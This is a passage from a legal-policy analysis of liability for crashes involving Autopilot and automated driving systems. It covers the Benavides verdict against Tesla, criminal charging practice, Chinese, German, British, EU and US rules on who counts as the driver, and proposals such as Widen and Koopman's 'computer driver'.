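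The jury also heard about Tesla's handling of the crash data. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had withheld Autopilot data from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla called this an irrelevant "sideshow" and cited Judge Bloom's pretrial finding that it had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But in October 2025, after the verdict, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

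These data mattered because McGee had been looking down and could not say what the car had detected. Without the data, the jury would have known much more about his failure than about the software's.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Before the reduction for McGee's share, the damages were $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's third of that $129 million came to about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

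Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025), while McGee had settled separately with the victims. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and Tesla appealed.

The size of the award depends on several separate arguments. The table shows what Tesla would owe under each outcome, in millions of dollars.

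| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict stands | 43 | 200 | 243 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | 43 | 128 | 170 |
| Punitive damages limited to Tesla's share | 43 | 43 | 85 |
| The same limit, with Tesla's lower estimate of the victims' losses | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| Tesla not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tesla bases the limit of three times compensation on a Florida statute and the stricter limit on the US Constitution. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla also claims that a pre-trial agreement sets the same three-times limit.

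On 9 July 2026 Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla. They asked the appeals court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or reduce them to "three times the net compensatory damages". They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society, and that the trial court had not applied Florida's limit on them.

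The word "net" could save Tesla about $72 million. A cap of three times Tesla's own share would be $128 million, while a cap of three times the full $129 million would be $387 million and leave the jury's award intact.

Business groups filed briefs on the same day. A lawyer for the free-market Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak by itself, because two parties can both be reckless, and one contributing more does not excuse the other. Tesla has a better argument in an earlier ruling. A Florida appeals court refused punitive damages over the 2019 Delray Beach crash because it considered Autopilot state of the art. Bloom replied that the plaintiffs in her case had more evidence that Tesla knew of the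 danger and could have reduced it.

The appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page on the case (2026) lists it as pending, with the last entry dated 9 July. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### Trials Tesla won and cases it settled

Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. In April a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to a driver who said Autopilot had steered her car into a kerb. In October a Riverside County jury rejected claims over a crash that had killed a driver and injured his two passengers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls the Riverside case the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. The driver had been drinking, and Tesla also disputed that Autopilot had been on.

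Unlike in these cases, the victims in Benavides were not in the Tesla. They had not chosen to use Autopilot or agreed to supervise it, so Tesla could blame the driver but not the people suing. The plaintiffs could also point to the lockout history and the dispute over data. Three verdicts are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

Most such cases never reach a jury. Before the Benavides trial, Fortune (2025) reported that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. In April 2024, Tesla settled with the family of the driver who died at Mountain View, just before the trial was due to start.

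In September 2026 Tesla settled another case over a fatal crash on confidential terms, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine at 70 mph on a California motorway. Data from the car showed that Autopilot had come on about 12 minutes earlier. His family argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to trust Autopilot too much, and Tesla replied that he had ignored its warnings. Before the settlement, the judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed the case to go to a jury trial.

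A settlement can pay a family years sooner than a trial and an appeal. But it does not establish whether the design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate or how much of the fault was the driver's, and it sets no precedent. If it keeps the evidence confidential, other victims may have to fight for the same engineering documents. The Mendoza Martinez case could have tested whether a manufacturer is liable for the death of a driver misled by its advertising, but left that question open.

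The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, undid a class action by buyers who say Tesla misled them with its claims about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

### Whom prosecutors charge

Criminal courts do not divide fault into percentages. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and in the best-known American cases they charged the person in the driver's seat.

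| Crash | Charge against the person | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, 2018: Uber test car | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment and three years' probation in 2023 | Prosecutors declined to charge Uber |
| Gardena, California, 2019: Tesla on Autopilot | Two counts of vehicular manslaughter | No-contest plea and two years' probation in 2023 | No charge against Tesla |
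| Philadelphia, 2024: Ford with BlueCruise | Homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, and other charges | Charged in September 2024 | No charge against Ford |
| Katy, Texas, 2026: Tesla with an FSD override | Manslaughter | Charged on 1 July 2026 | No charge against Tesla |

In Tempe, a test car that was driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. Uber employed an operator to watch the road, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. When it detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, it held back braking for one second because Uber wanted to prevent needless emergency stops. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

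Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly. The operator's duty was clearer than an ordinary motorist's because watching the road was her job. Only she got a criminal record, even though Uber had made the rule that removed most of the car's remaining chance to brake.

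In the Gardena case, the driver's Tesla left a motorway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda, killing two people. In the Philadelphia case, the driver's drinking and speeding gave prosecutors a strong case that did not depend on Ford's BlueCruise. The Katy case may be harder because the charge requires proof of recklessness and the driver says he lost consciousness.

Prosecutors rarely charge companies, partly because they must prove a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and in a large firm the relevant knowledge may be scattered among many people. The driver has usually accepted a duty to watch, if only through an on-screen message, which gives the company a ready defence. It is also hard to call a design criminal when it meets official standards, and few official standards cover Level 2 systems. A company cannot go to prison, so prosecutors may leave the matter to regulators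 and civil courts.

A manufacturer can still be convicted. The Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, and American prosecutors charged Boeing over the 737 MAX, though for deceiving a regulator rather than for the deaths. In Benavides, a civil jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla under a standard that Florida's courts compare to manslaughter, but the plaintiffs needed only clear and convincing evidence, which is less than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction.

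### The four layers of the Chinese opinion

China's Supreme People's Court gave judges more general instructions in its 2026 opinion on disputes involving AI. The lawyer Tian Yongwei, on the panel whose discussion 刘 reports, describes four layers of civil liability:

1. Ordinary traffic law comes first. The police decide how far each party was responsible, and compulsory insurance pays before the person at fault does. If a car hits a pedestrian and neither is at fault, the car's side still pays up to 10% of the loss.
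2. If a defect in the car caused the crash, the victim can claim from the maker or seller. The victim has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but not that the company was careless.
3. If a defect and the driver's fault combined to cause the harm, the victim can claim from both. Tian gives the example of a driver who falls asleep with his hands off the wheel while the system fails to sound the alarm it should have given.
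4. If a maker or seller misleads consumers about what a system can do, they can claim compensation. In cases of fraud they can get their money back and three times the price on top.

The third layer is the closest to Benavides. It relies on an article of the Civil Code under which each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or an equal share if the court cannot work the shares out. If the car records too little data, a court could therefore order an equal split whatever really happened, which would benefit a manufacturer whose software caused most of the harm.

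A lawyer from the carmaker Geely, on the same panel, advises drivers to ask the manufacturer immediately to preserve its logs, including any takeover requests. If the manufacturer refuses to hand them over, drivers can ask the authorities or a court to order it to, 刘 reports.

The fourth layer protects consumers, so it would give a pedestrian no direct claim over misleading advertising. Bloom's ruling on misrepresentation had a similar limit. In both systems, an injured bystander has a better chance if they use the advertising as evidence that a defect made drivers rely on the car too much.

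Under Chinese law, traffic penalties fall on the driver and there is no way to pass them to the manufacturer. If a Level 2 system runs a red light by itself, the driver gets the fine and the penalty points. Criminal liability also stays with the driver. In the court's guiding case, a drunk man switched on driver assistance in September 2025, used an illegal device to fool the monitoring system and went to sleep in the passenger seat until the car eventually stopped in the road. Judges treated him as the driver throughout and sentenced him to a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan.

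That extends the reasoning in Packin to a man who was not in the driver's seat. Applying it to him is fair because he had deliberately bypassed a safeguard. It would be harsher on a driver whose Level 2 car ran a red light before he could brake, but the rule on fines makes no exception for him.

Manufacturers could face criminal charges for false advertising or for selling products that break mandatory safety standards. A former Beijing prosecutor on the panel said the second charge was only theoretically possible for driver-assistance systems. He thought it applied more directly to companies that make devices to defeat driver monitoring.

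### What the percentages measure

The causal formulas for measuring how much each party influenced the crash do not produce the verdict's split of 67% and 33%. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, and the plaintiffs argued that the car could have prevented it by braking when it detected the Tahoe. If the plaintiffs were right, both Chockler and Halpern's measure and the Shapley value would give McGee and the car equal scores.

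The jury had to compare McGee's fault with Tesla's, and the result depended on how far back it looked. The plaintiffs' own expert accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the collision during the final five seconds. Tesla had more influence in the three months before, when it decided what would happen after each of the 23 lockouts. A jury that considered only the last five seconds would probably have given Tesla a smaller share of the fault.

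The jury's decision to assign McGee 67% of the fault is also consistent with research on blame, in which people tend to blame the human more when a human and a machine both err. But McGee made an obvious and serious mistake, so his larger share does not show that the jury was biased.

With punitive damages included, Tesla's share of the damages was more than double its share of the fault. Tesla's part was 74% of a $329 million total, which includes McGee's share of the compensation, about $86 million.

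Deterrence can justify such a gap. In a 1998 paper, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that a company that escapes paying for some of the harm it causes should pay more when a court does hold it liable. If it pays in one case out of four, its total payment in that case should be four times the harm. Tesla's $243 million is 5.7 times its share of the compensation, which would be about right if it paid for between one in five and one in six of the harms it was responsible for. Confidential settlements make it impossible to check the true proportion. If Tesla pays in most cases, the states have a point about excessive deterrence, but if it seldom pays, even $243 million may be too little.

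The jury did not divide fault by ability to pay, since it gave the larger share to a private individual. In a 1996 study by the psychologist Robert MacCoun, mock jurors treated companies more harshly than individuals but did not treat rich individuals more harshly than poor ones, which also suggests that wealth matters less than people think.

A defendant's ability to pay matters more when victims try to collect the money. Few drivers could pay $86 million, and because Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share, the victims cannot recover the shortfall from Tesla. In states that let a victim collect the full compensation from any liable defendant, Tesla could have to pay nearly all of it even if a jury found it only 10% at fault.

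## Laws that decide who counts as the driver at each moment

In Benavides, a jury had to decide after the crash how much McGee and Tesla were each at fault. Legislators can settle part of that question in advance by deciding who counts as the driver while a system is on, and when that status returns to the person in the seat. Germany did this in 2017 and Britain in 2024, and China proposed a draft in August 2026, but they chose different moments for driver status to change.

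### One speeding car under four laws

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 120 km/h on a motorway and fails to slow down when it enters roadworks where the limit is 80. The car might break the limit before it issues a takeover request, during the ten seconds the person has to respond, after that time runs out, or once the person is steering again. The table shows who is responsible for the speeding in each case.

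| Law | System driving, no request yet | Request running | Time expired, car stopping by itself | Person back in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The person is the driver, but probably not at fault | The driver, if they were slow to take over | The driver, for not responding | The driver |
| Britain (2024 Act, once fully in force) | The company faces penalties and the person is immune | The same | The person loses immunity; the company may still face penalties | The driver |
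| China (2026 draft) | The manufacturer or importer | The manufacturer or importer | The manufacturer or importer | The driver |
| Florida | The system itself counts as the operator | The same | The same | The driver |

Under all four laws, a person who is steering again is the driver, and a person using a Level 2 system is the driver throughout. The person in the seat in San Antonio, Katy and Anhui would have been the driver under any of these laws.

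The table covers only traffic offences, not who pays if the car hits a road worker. In Germany and Britain, that barely changes from one stage to the next because a motor insurer normally pays first.

### Germany: still the driver, but free to look away

Under section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on a highly automated driving function remains the driver while the system steers. Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so if the system asks, or if they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

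The duty to notice obvious circumstances is hard to combine with permission to look away. A driver watching a film would feel a burst tyre but might not see that the lane markings had disappeared. A court would have to decide what was obvious to a driver who was allowed to look away.

A German speeding fine requires intent or negligence. A driver who was lawfully reading when the automated driving system missed a speed limit sign probably showed neither, so the police might have nobody to fine. This responsibility gap is small for speeding but more serious when somebody dies.

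The rules on compensation do not have this gap. The vehicle's *keeper*, usually the owner, has to pay for injuries caused by its operation even if nobody was careless. The driver is liable too, unless they can show that they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance covers both, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the car was defective. In 2017 legislators doubled the limit on the keeper's liability to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries caused by automated driving. Drivers are less well protected, because the keeper's liability does not cover injuries to the person operating the vehicle. A driver injured by the system's mistake may have to sue the manufacturer.

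Section 63a requires the car to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover, or the system malfunctions. Bellet and colleagues point out that third parties can access these data to find out whether the driver or the automated function was at fault, but the stored times and positions show only when control changed.

Germany kept a human driver in its law partly because the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas trace the influence of such treaties on European law in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*. Since July 2022, an amendment has treated the driver requirement as met while an automated system that complies with national and international rules is driving. Countries that follow the treaty therefore have more freedom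 now than Germany had in 2017.

### Britain: immunity until the deadline

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the *user-in-charge*, a person who sits where they could control the car but is not controlling it while a government-authorised self-driving feature is on. A user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives. They must still be licensed and sober, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

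The Act calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. The user keeps their immunity until the time to respond runs out or they take control, whichever comes first. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds. The requirements for each authorised feature must give the user enough time to take over safely and set out what the car does if nobody responds. This is more flexible than a fixed ten seconds, but the driver has to know which deadline applies to the car they are in.

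Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, asked whether users-in-charge would have to step in unprompted if they thought the car was driving dangerously. Under the Act, their immunity does not depend on doing so. A user who happened to look up, saw the car heading for a cyclist and did nothing would commit no driving offence, though most people would blame them. But a duty to step in unprompted would be worse for other users, because in practice they would have to keep watching.

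Once the deadline passes, the user can be prosecuted for what the car does next, even though the car is still driving. Ji Xuehong's account of the Chinese standard had the same odd feature, but the British version is easier to justify. Parliament needed a penalty for people who ignore a transition demand, and an offence such as careless driving still requires the prosecution to show that the user fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. A user who had fallen ill would therefore have a good defence, while one who had kept watching a film would not.

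For each authorised vehicle, a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* has to make sure that it keeps driving safely and legally. If the car speeds, the government can fine the company, order it to correct the fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, which would stop people using the feature in every car of that type. The company does not get a speeding ticket. Withholding safety information from the government, or giving false information, is a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured as a result. Such an offence might be useful in cases like Benavides, where Tesla wrongly said that data did not exist.

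### Britain's insurer pays first

Britain's compensation rules predate the user-in-charge role. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that anyone was negligent or that the software was defective. *Governing autonomous vehicles* (2018) describes the bill that became this law as removing the ambiguity about how liability is divided between insurers and insured victims.

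Unlike German keeper liability, the scheme also covers the person in the driver's seat. The insurer can refuse to pay that person if the accident was entirely due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. It can also limit its liability if the insured person altered the software or failed to install an update that they knew was critical to safety.

A late handover would be the hardest test of the scheme. Suppose the car hands control to a person one second before it hits a pedestrian. Under ordinary rules, the pedestrian would have to prove that the person was negligent, which might be impossible. But the 2018 Act also covers accidents that an automated vehicle partly caused while driving itself, and the pedestrian could argue that the late handover was a partial cause. If that argument succeeded, the insurer would pay and could later dispute responsibility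 for the last second with the manufacturer.

Private motorists in Britain can't yet rely on most of this. The 2024 Act became law in May of that year, but the government is bringing it into force in stages. In June 2025 ministers announced that they would bring forward the permits for self-driving taxis and buses, with pilots from spring 2026. They aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody driving a privately owned car in December 2026 has user-in-charge immunity. A person who switches on driver assistance in Britain today is still the driver for all legal purposes.

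### China's draft: the manufacturer answers for violations

China's legislature first considered a full revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026) summarises the draft's chapter on automated vehicles in English. Under Article 97, when a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated-driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer answers for it. The Chinese phrase for "answers for it", which 刘 quotes, is 接受处理, roughly "submit to being dealt with". It implies receiving a penalty, whereas the English translations say the company "handles" the violation, which sounds more like an administrative task.

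If the company believes that the violation had nothing to do with the automated-driving function, for example because the person in the seat might have grabbed the wheel, it has to prove it. Putting the burden on the company makes sense because it has the logs and the engineers to interpret them. But the company would be using its own data to defend itself, so the police need a way to check the evidence. After a crash, Article 98 lets them retrieve the car's data and send it to a qualified outside body, and the company has to cooperate.

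*Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, an unofficial translation of the full text, has no rule about takeover requests in its chapter on automated vehicles. Responsibility depends only on whether the automated driving function is active. If a driver ignores a request and the car brings itself to a stop, the function is still on, so the manufacturer would be responsible for any violation. This is the opposite of the ten-second rule in Ji's account of the technical standard. However, the Ministry of Public Security will write the detailed rules for handling violations under Article 103 and could add a takeover deadline.

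If the system switches itself off one second before the car runs a red light, the function is no longer active, so on the plain wording the person is responsible. A rule that also covered violations in the first few seconds after the system disengages would fix this problem, much as the American reporting order covers the 30 seconds before a crash.

The rules for Level 2 cars do not change. Article 95 applies the ordinary rules to cars that have only driver assistance and to automated cars whose self-driving function is off. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told 刘 that a driver using assistance is still driving, but that when a system replaces the driver, it is no longer appropriate to hold the driver responsible.

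### A violation is not a compensation claim

Article 97 concerns traffic violations and does not make manufacturers pay for crashes. Article 91 governs compensation and keeps the usual Chinese order, in which insurance comes first and fault is considered second. The motor vehicle's side still pays for an injured pedestrian who was not at fault, but the draft does not specify who that side is when the car was driving itself and its owner was lawfully looking away.

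Under Article 93, manufacturers and sellers are liable for crashes that defective vehicles cause, "in accordance with the law". The special burden of proof in Article 97 does not apply to these claims. If a car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, the manufacturer could be penalized, but the pedestrian would still have to prove a defect to get compensation from the manufacturer. The penalty would be useful evidence, since it is hard to argue that a car that runs red lights by itself is not defective.

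Two other articles address causes of bad handovers. The manufacturer must make sure that the function cannot be activated outside its design conditions, which Tesla had not done on Card Sound Road. Under Article 102, it must also train owners to use the automated-driving function and handle emergencies, and it may not advertise the function for use beyond its design conditions. The manufacturer, which knows the system best, would thus take on part of the training role that airlines have for pilots. The benefit will depend on whether owners practise taking over or just watch a video.

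The legislature published the draft on 28 August for 30 days of public comment, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post*. Chinese bills usually go through three readings, and this one does not appear to have passed by early December 2026, so its wording and the burden of proof may change.

### The European Union: proving a defect becomes easier

The European Union lets each member state decide who the driver is, but it has common rules on defective products. A new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. A car sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, so for several years two similar cars in the same crash could fall under different rules.

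As under the old directive, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The new directive makes this easier in several ways that matter for a switch of control:

- Software counts as a product, including software that arrives in an update. A company that supplied the arbiter as a component can be liable alongside the carmaker.
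- A manufacturer normally escapes liability for a defect that did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was within its control.
- If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
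- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.

If a Level 3 car hands over control without the warning that Regulation 157 requires, and a crash follows, that breach is enough for a court to presume a defect. Suppose a Level 2 car sold in 2027 hits a stationary vehicle, as the Ford did in San Antonio. The family could ask for the tests behind the cut-off speed and the 0.2-second glance, and if the manufacturer refused, the court would presume a defect. In both cases the manufacturer has to disprove the defect, and can do so with good evidence.

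The directive also helps bystanders, because a manufacturer's liability does not shrink when someone else, such as the driver, contributed to the harm. Suppose a pedestrian suffers losses of €9 million and the driver was two thirds at fault. Under a rule like Florida's, the manufacturer pays €3 million and the pedestrian has to seek the rest from the driver. Under the directive, the pedestrian can collect all €9 million from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover the driver's share. If the driver is injured, however, a court can reduce their compensation for their own fault.

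Manufacturers can still avoid liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has excluded this defence. This defence should rarely help with handovers, since Bainbridge described in 1983 how hard it is to supervise automation.

Gless and Ligeti (2023) found in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* that criminal liability did not yet play a role in the EU's plans for automated driving. France has made its own rules, and since 2022 its drivers have not been criminally liable for what an automated system does while it has control under its conditions of use. A manufacturer that was at fault can be liable for an injury or death during that time. The driver's protection ends when they take over or when the time to respond to a request to take over runs out, as under British law.

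### The United States: fifty answers and no national law

The U.S. federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman (2023) point out in *Winning the Imitation Game* that this division stops working well when the driver becomes a piece of equipment. Ng (2024) found in *Back in the Driver's Seat* that the federal government had provided only voluntary guidance and that state laws differed.

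Florida traffic law treats an engaged automated driving system as the operator. This protects the person in the seat, but software cannot pay a fine. In Texas, a 2017 law made the system's owner the operator for traffic offences. The law defined an automated system as one that can both drive and carry out its own fallback. A Level 3 system relies on a person for the fallback, so a Texan in a Level 3 car would probably still be the driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

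Most states have not changed their rules on compensation. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* argues that this suggests dozens of legislatures consider existing liability rules adequate for now. But they may not have faced the question, because few people in the United States have driven a Level 3 car. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman asked whether the person could be liable for a crash immediately after a takeover request or only after a grace period. No American state had adopted the ten-second period used in the United Nations rule. They also asked who would be criminally responsible if an automated car ran a red light and killed someone without requesting a takeover.

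Congress has been trying to pass a national law since 2017. The House approved the SELF DRIVE Act that year, but the Senate never voted on its own version. In July 2023, Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell argued for their competing House bills at a hearing. AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone* reports that the hearing ended with promises to write a joint bill. A later version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. A national law of this kind would mainly regulate vehicle safety and leave most questions about who pays after a crash to the states.

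### The awkward middle

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, have drafted a statute that state legislatures could adopt. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) replaces the SAE levels with four modes for legal purposes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. In conventional mode a person drives, and in autonomous mode nobody needs to. In supervisory mode, the "awkward middle" of the title, the car drives and a person has some duty to help. This mode covers cars at both Level 2 and Level 3.

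Their main device is a legal fiction, the *computer driver*. A computer driver is negligent if it drives worse than an attentive and unimpaired person would have in the same situation, and the manufacturer pays for that negligence. Software cannot really be careless, but the fiction simplifies trials. In a negligence claim, the jury can ask whether a reasonable driver would have run the stop sign, whereas a product defect claim requires experts on both sides to argue about code and alternative designs. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, would keep product liability for its more usual role instead of making it the only remedy for everyday crashes.

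While the computer driver is steering, it has the duty of care. According to Koopman's summary in AutoVision News, the duty can return to the person when the system asks for a takeover or when the person ignores warnings from the driver monitor. In both cases, the person has a "10-second safe harbor" before the duty passes to them. Widen and Koopman (2024), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, turn this into a rule that a jury can't override, under which the person cannot be at fault as a matter of law for part of the takeover period.

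The person still has obligations. Koopman lists a duty to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know they had to. The manufacturer needs effective driver monitoring so that the person does not become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

The difference from existing law is greatest at Level 2. In San Antonio, an attentive person would have seen the stopped Honda and braked. BlueCruise was steering and did neither, so the computer driver would have been negligent and Ford would have had to pay. Ford could argue that the driver was also at fault, but it would have to explain why its own monitor had classed him as attentive. In the Xiaomi crash, the impact came within four seconds of the warning, well inside the safe harbour.

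That second result holds only if the ten-second protection continues after the person grabs the wheel. It should, because otherwise a driver who tried to avoid the barrier would be worse off in law than one who sat still. The law would need an exception for someone who did something reckless during that period, such as accelerating at a pedestrian.

The best objection is that ten seconds is the wrong length for many drivers. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, some people needed more than 20 seconds to resume driving, while others were ready in two or three. The rule would therefore blame some people who could not have responded in time and excuse others who could. A legislature could reply that both sides know a fixed period in advance. Estimating each driver's proper reaction time in court would lead to the kind of expert dispute that the proposal is meant to avoid. The reply is stronger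 if ten seconds is a minimum and the period is longer where the manufacturer's own tests show that its drivers need more time.

Making steering the test also works poorly when control is split. In Katy, the published record doesn't show who turned the wheel. In Benavides, Autopilot steered while McGee set the speed, so under the proposal the computer driver would have had the duty of care. That seems right for the stop sign but wrong for the 62 mph speed. Comparative fault could account for the speed, as it did at the trial, so the proposal would reduce arguments about percentages of fault but not end them.

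### Making the manufacturer pay for everything

A simpler rule would make the manufacturer pay whenever its system was driving, without comparing the system's driving to a careful person's. *Grounding the case for a European approach* (Bertolini and Riccaboni, 2020) argues for naming a single responsible party in advance, so that victims can bring their claims to one place. The manufacturer is an obvious candidate because it controls the design and can spread the cost over every car it sells.

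The most serious reason for caution is that manufacturers may pay a larger share of crash costs, and more in total, even if automation reduces the number of crashes (Marchant, 2020). Suppose that people driving ordinary cars have 1,000 crashes a year and manufacturers pay for 20 of them. If automation cuts the number to 200 but manufacturers pay for all of them, they pay for ten times as many crashes even though the roads are much safer. Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, also expects juries to be harsh on unfamiliar AI and to award larger punitive damages more often. Manufacturers might respond by delaying a system that would save lives.

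Higher car prices could cover much of this cost. In the example, drivers' insurers no longer pay for the other 980 crashes, so premiums should fall by more than car prices rise. Punitive damages are harder to pass on because nobody can predict them. A company can insure more easily against costs like the $43 million in compensation that Tesla owed in Benavides than against the additional $200 million in punitive damages. But a legislature can cap punitive damages or exclude them from a strict liability scheme.

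Strict liability fits Level 3 and above better than Level 2. If a Level 2 manufacturer had to pay even when a driver climbed into the passenger seat, as the driver did in the Chinese guiding case, careful owners would pay for reckless ones through higher car prices.

Jeffrey Gurney, an American legal scholar, suggested making the manufacturer's share of liability depend on the state of the person in the driver's seat. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes his proposal. The manufacturer would be automatically liable if that person was disabled, and at least partly liable if they were distracted and relying on the system. A person who appeared attentive would be solely liable, even if the system was in full control. The proposal follows the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability, but it gives people a reason to stay distracted, since a driver who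 looked up from a film would become more liable.

### Keeping the driver liable and insuring the driver

The third approach, which Germany comes closest to, leaves the driver or keeper liable and relies on insurance to pay. Victims get paid faster because they deal with an insurer and do not have to understand the software. Legislators also don't have to decide who was driving in each second, because the same policy pays regardless.

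The weakness is that the person who pays for the insurance didn't design the handover. If the insurer covers every crash and raises premiums, the manufacturer has little financial reason to give drivers more warning. The driver also stays on record as the liable party, and so takes the blame for a handover someone else designed, even though the insurer pays for the damage.

Supporters can answer that insurers are better able than an injured pedestrian to take on a carmaker. They see hundreds of similar crashes, employ their own engineers and can sue to recover what they have paid. If one model keeps handing over control too late, its insurers will notice before any single victim could. They could then charge more to insure that model, which would make it harder to sell.

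This answer depends on evidence. An insurer that can't find out whether the car issued a takeover request will usually find it cheaper to pay and raise premiums than to sue. Germany's stored times and positions are useful, but a claim about a late handover would also need the system's commands and alerts. The new EU directive may help because an insurer that has taken over a victim's claim can also request disclosure.

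For Level 3 cars, having the insurer pay first works well with having the manufacturer pay in the end, and the British scheme already allows for both. Level 2 is harder because none of the new laws about who is driving applies to it, and its crashes are the ones killing people. Of the proposals, Widen and Koopman's would change the outcome most for Level 2, and manufacturers have the most reason to oppose it.
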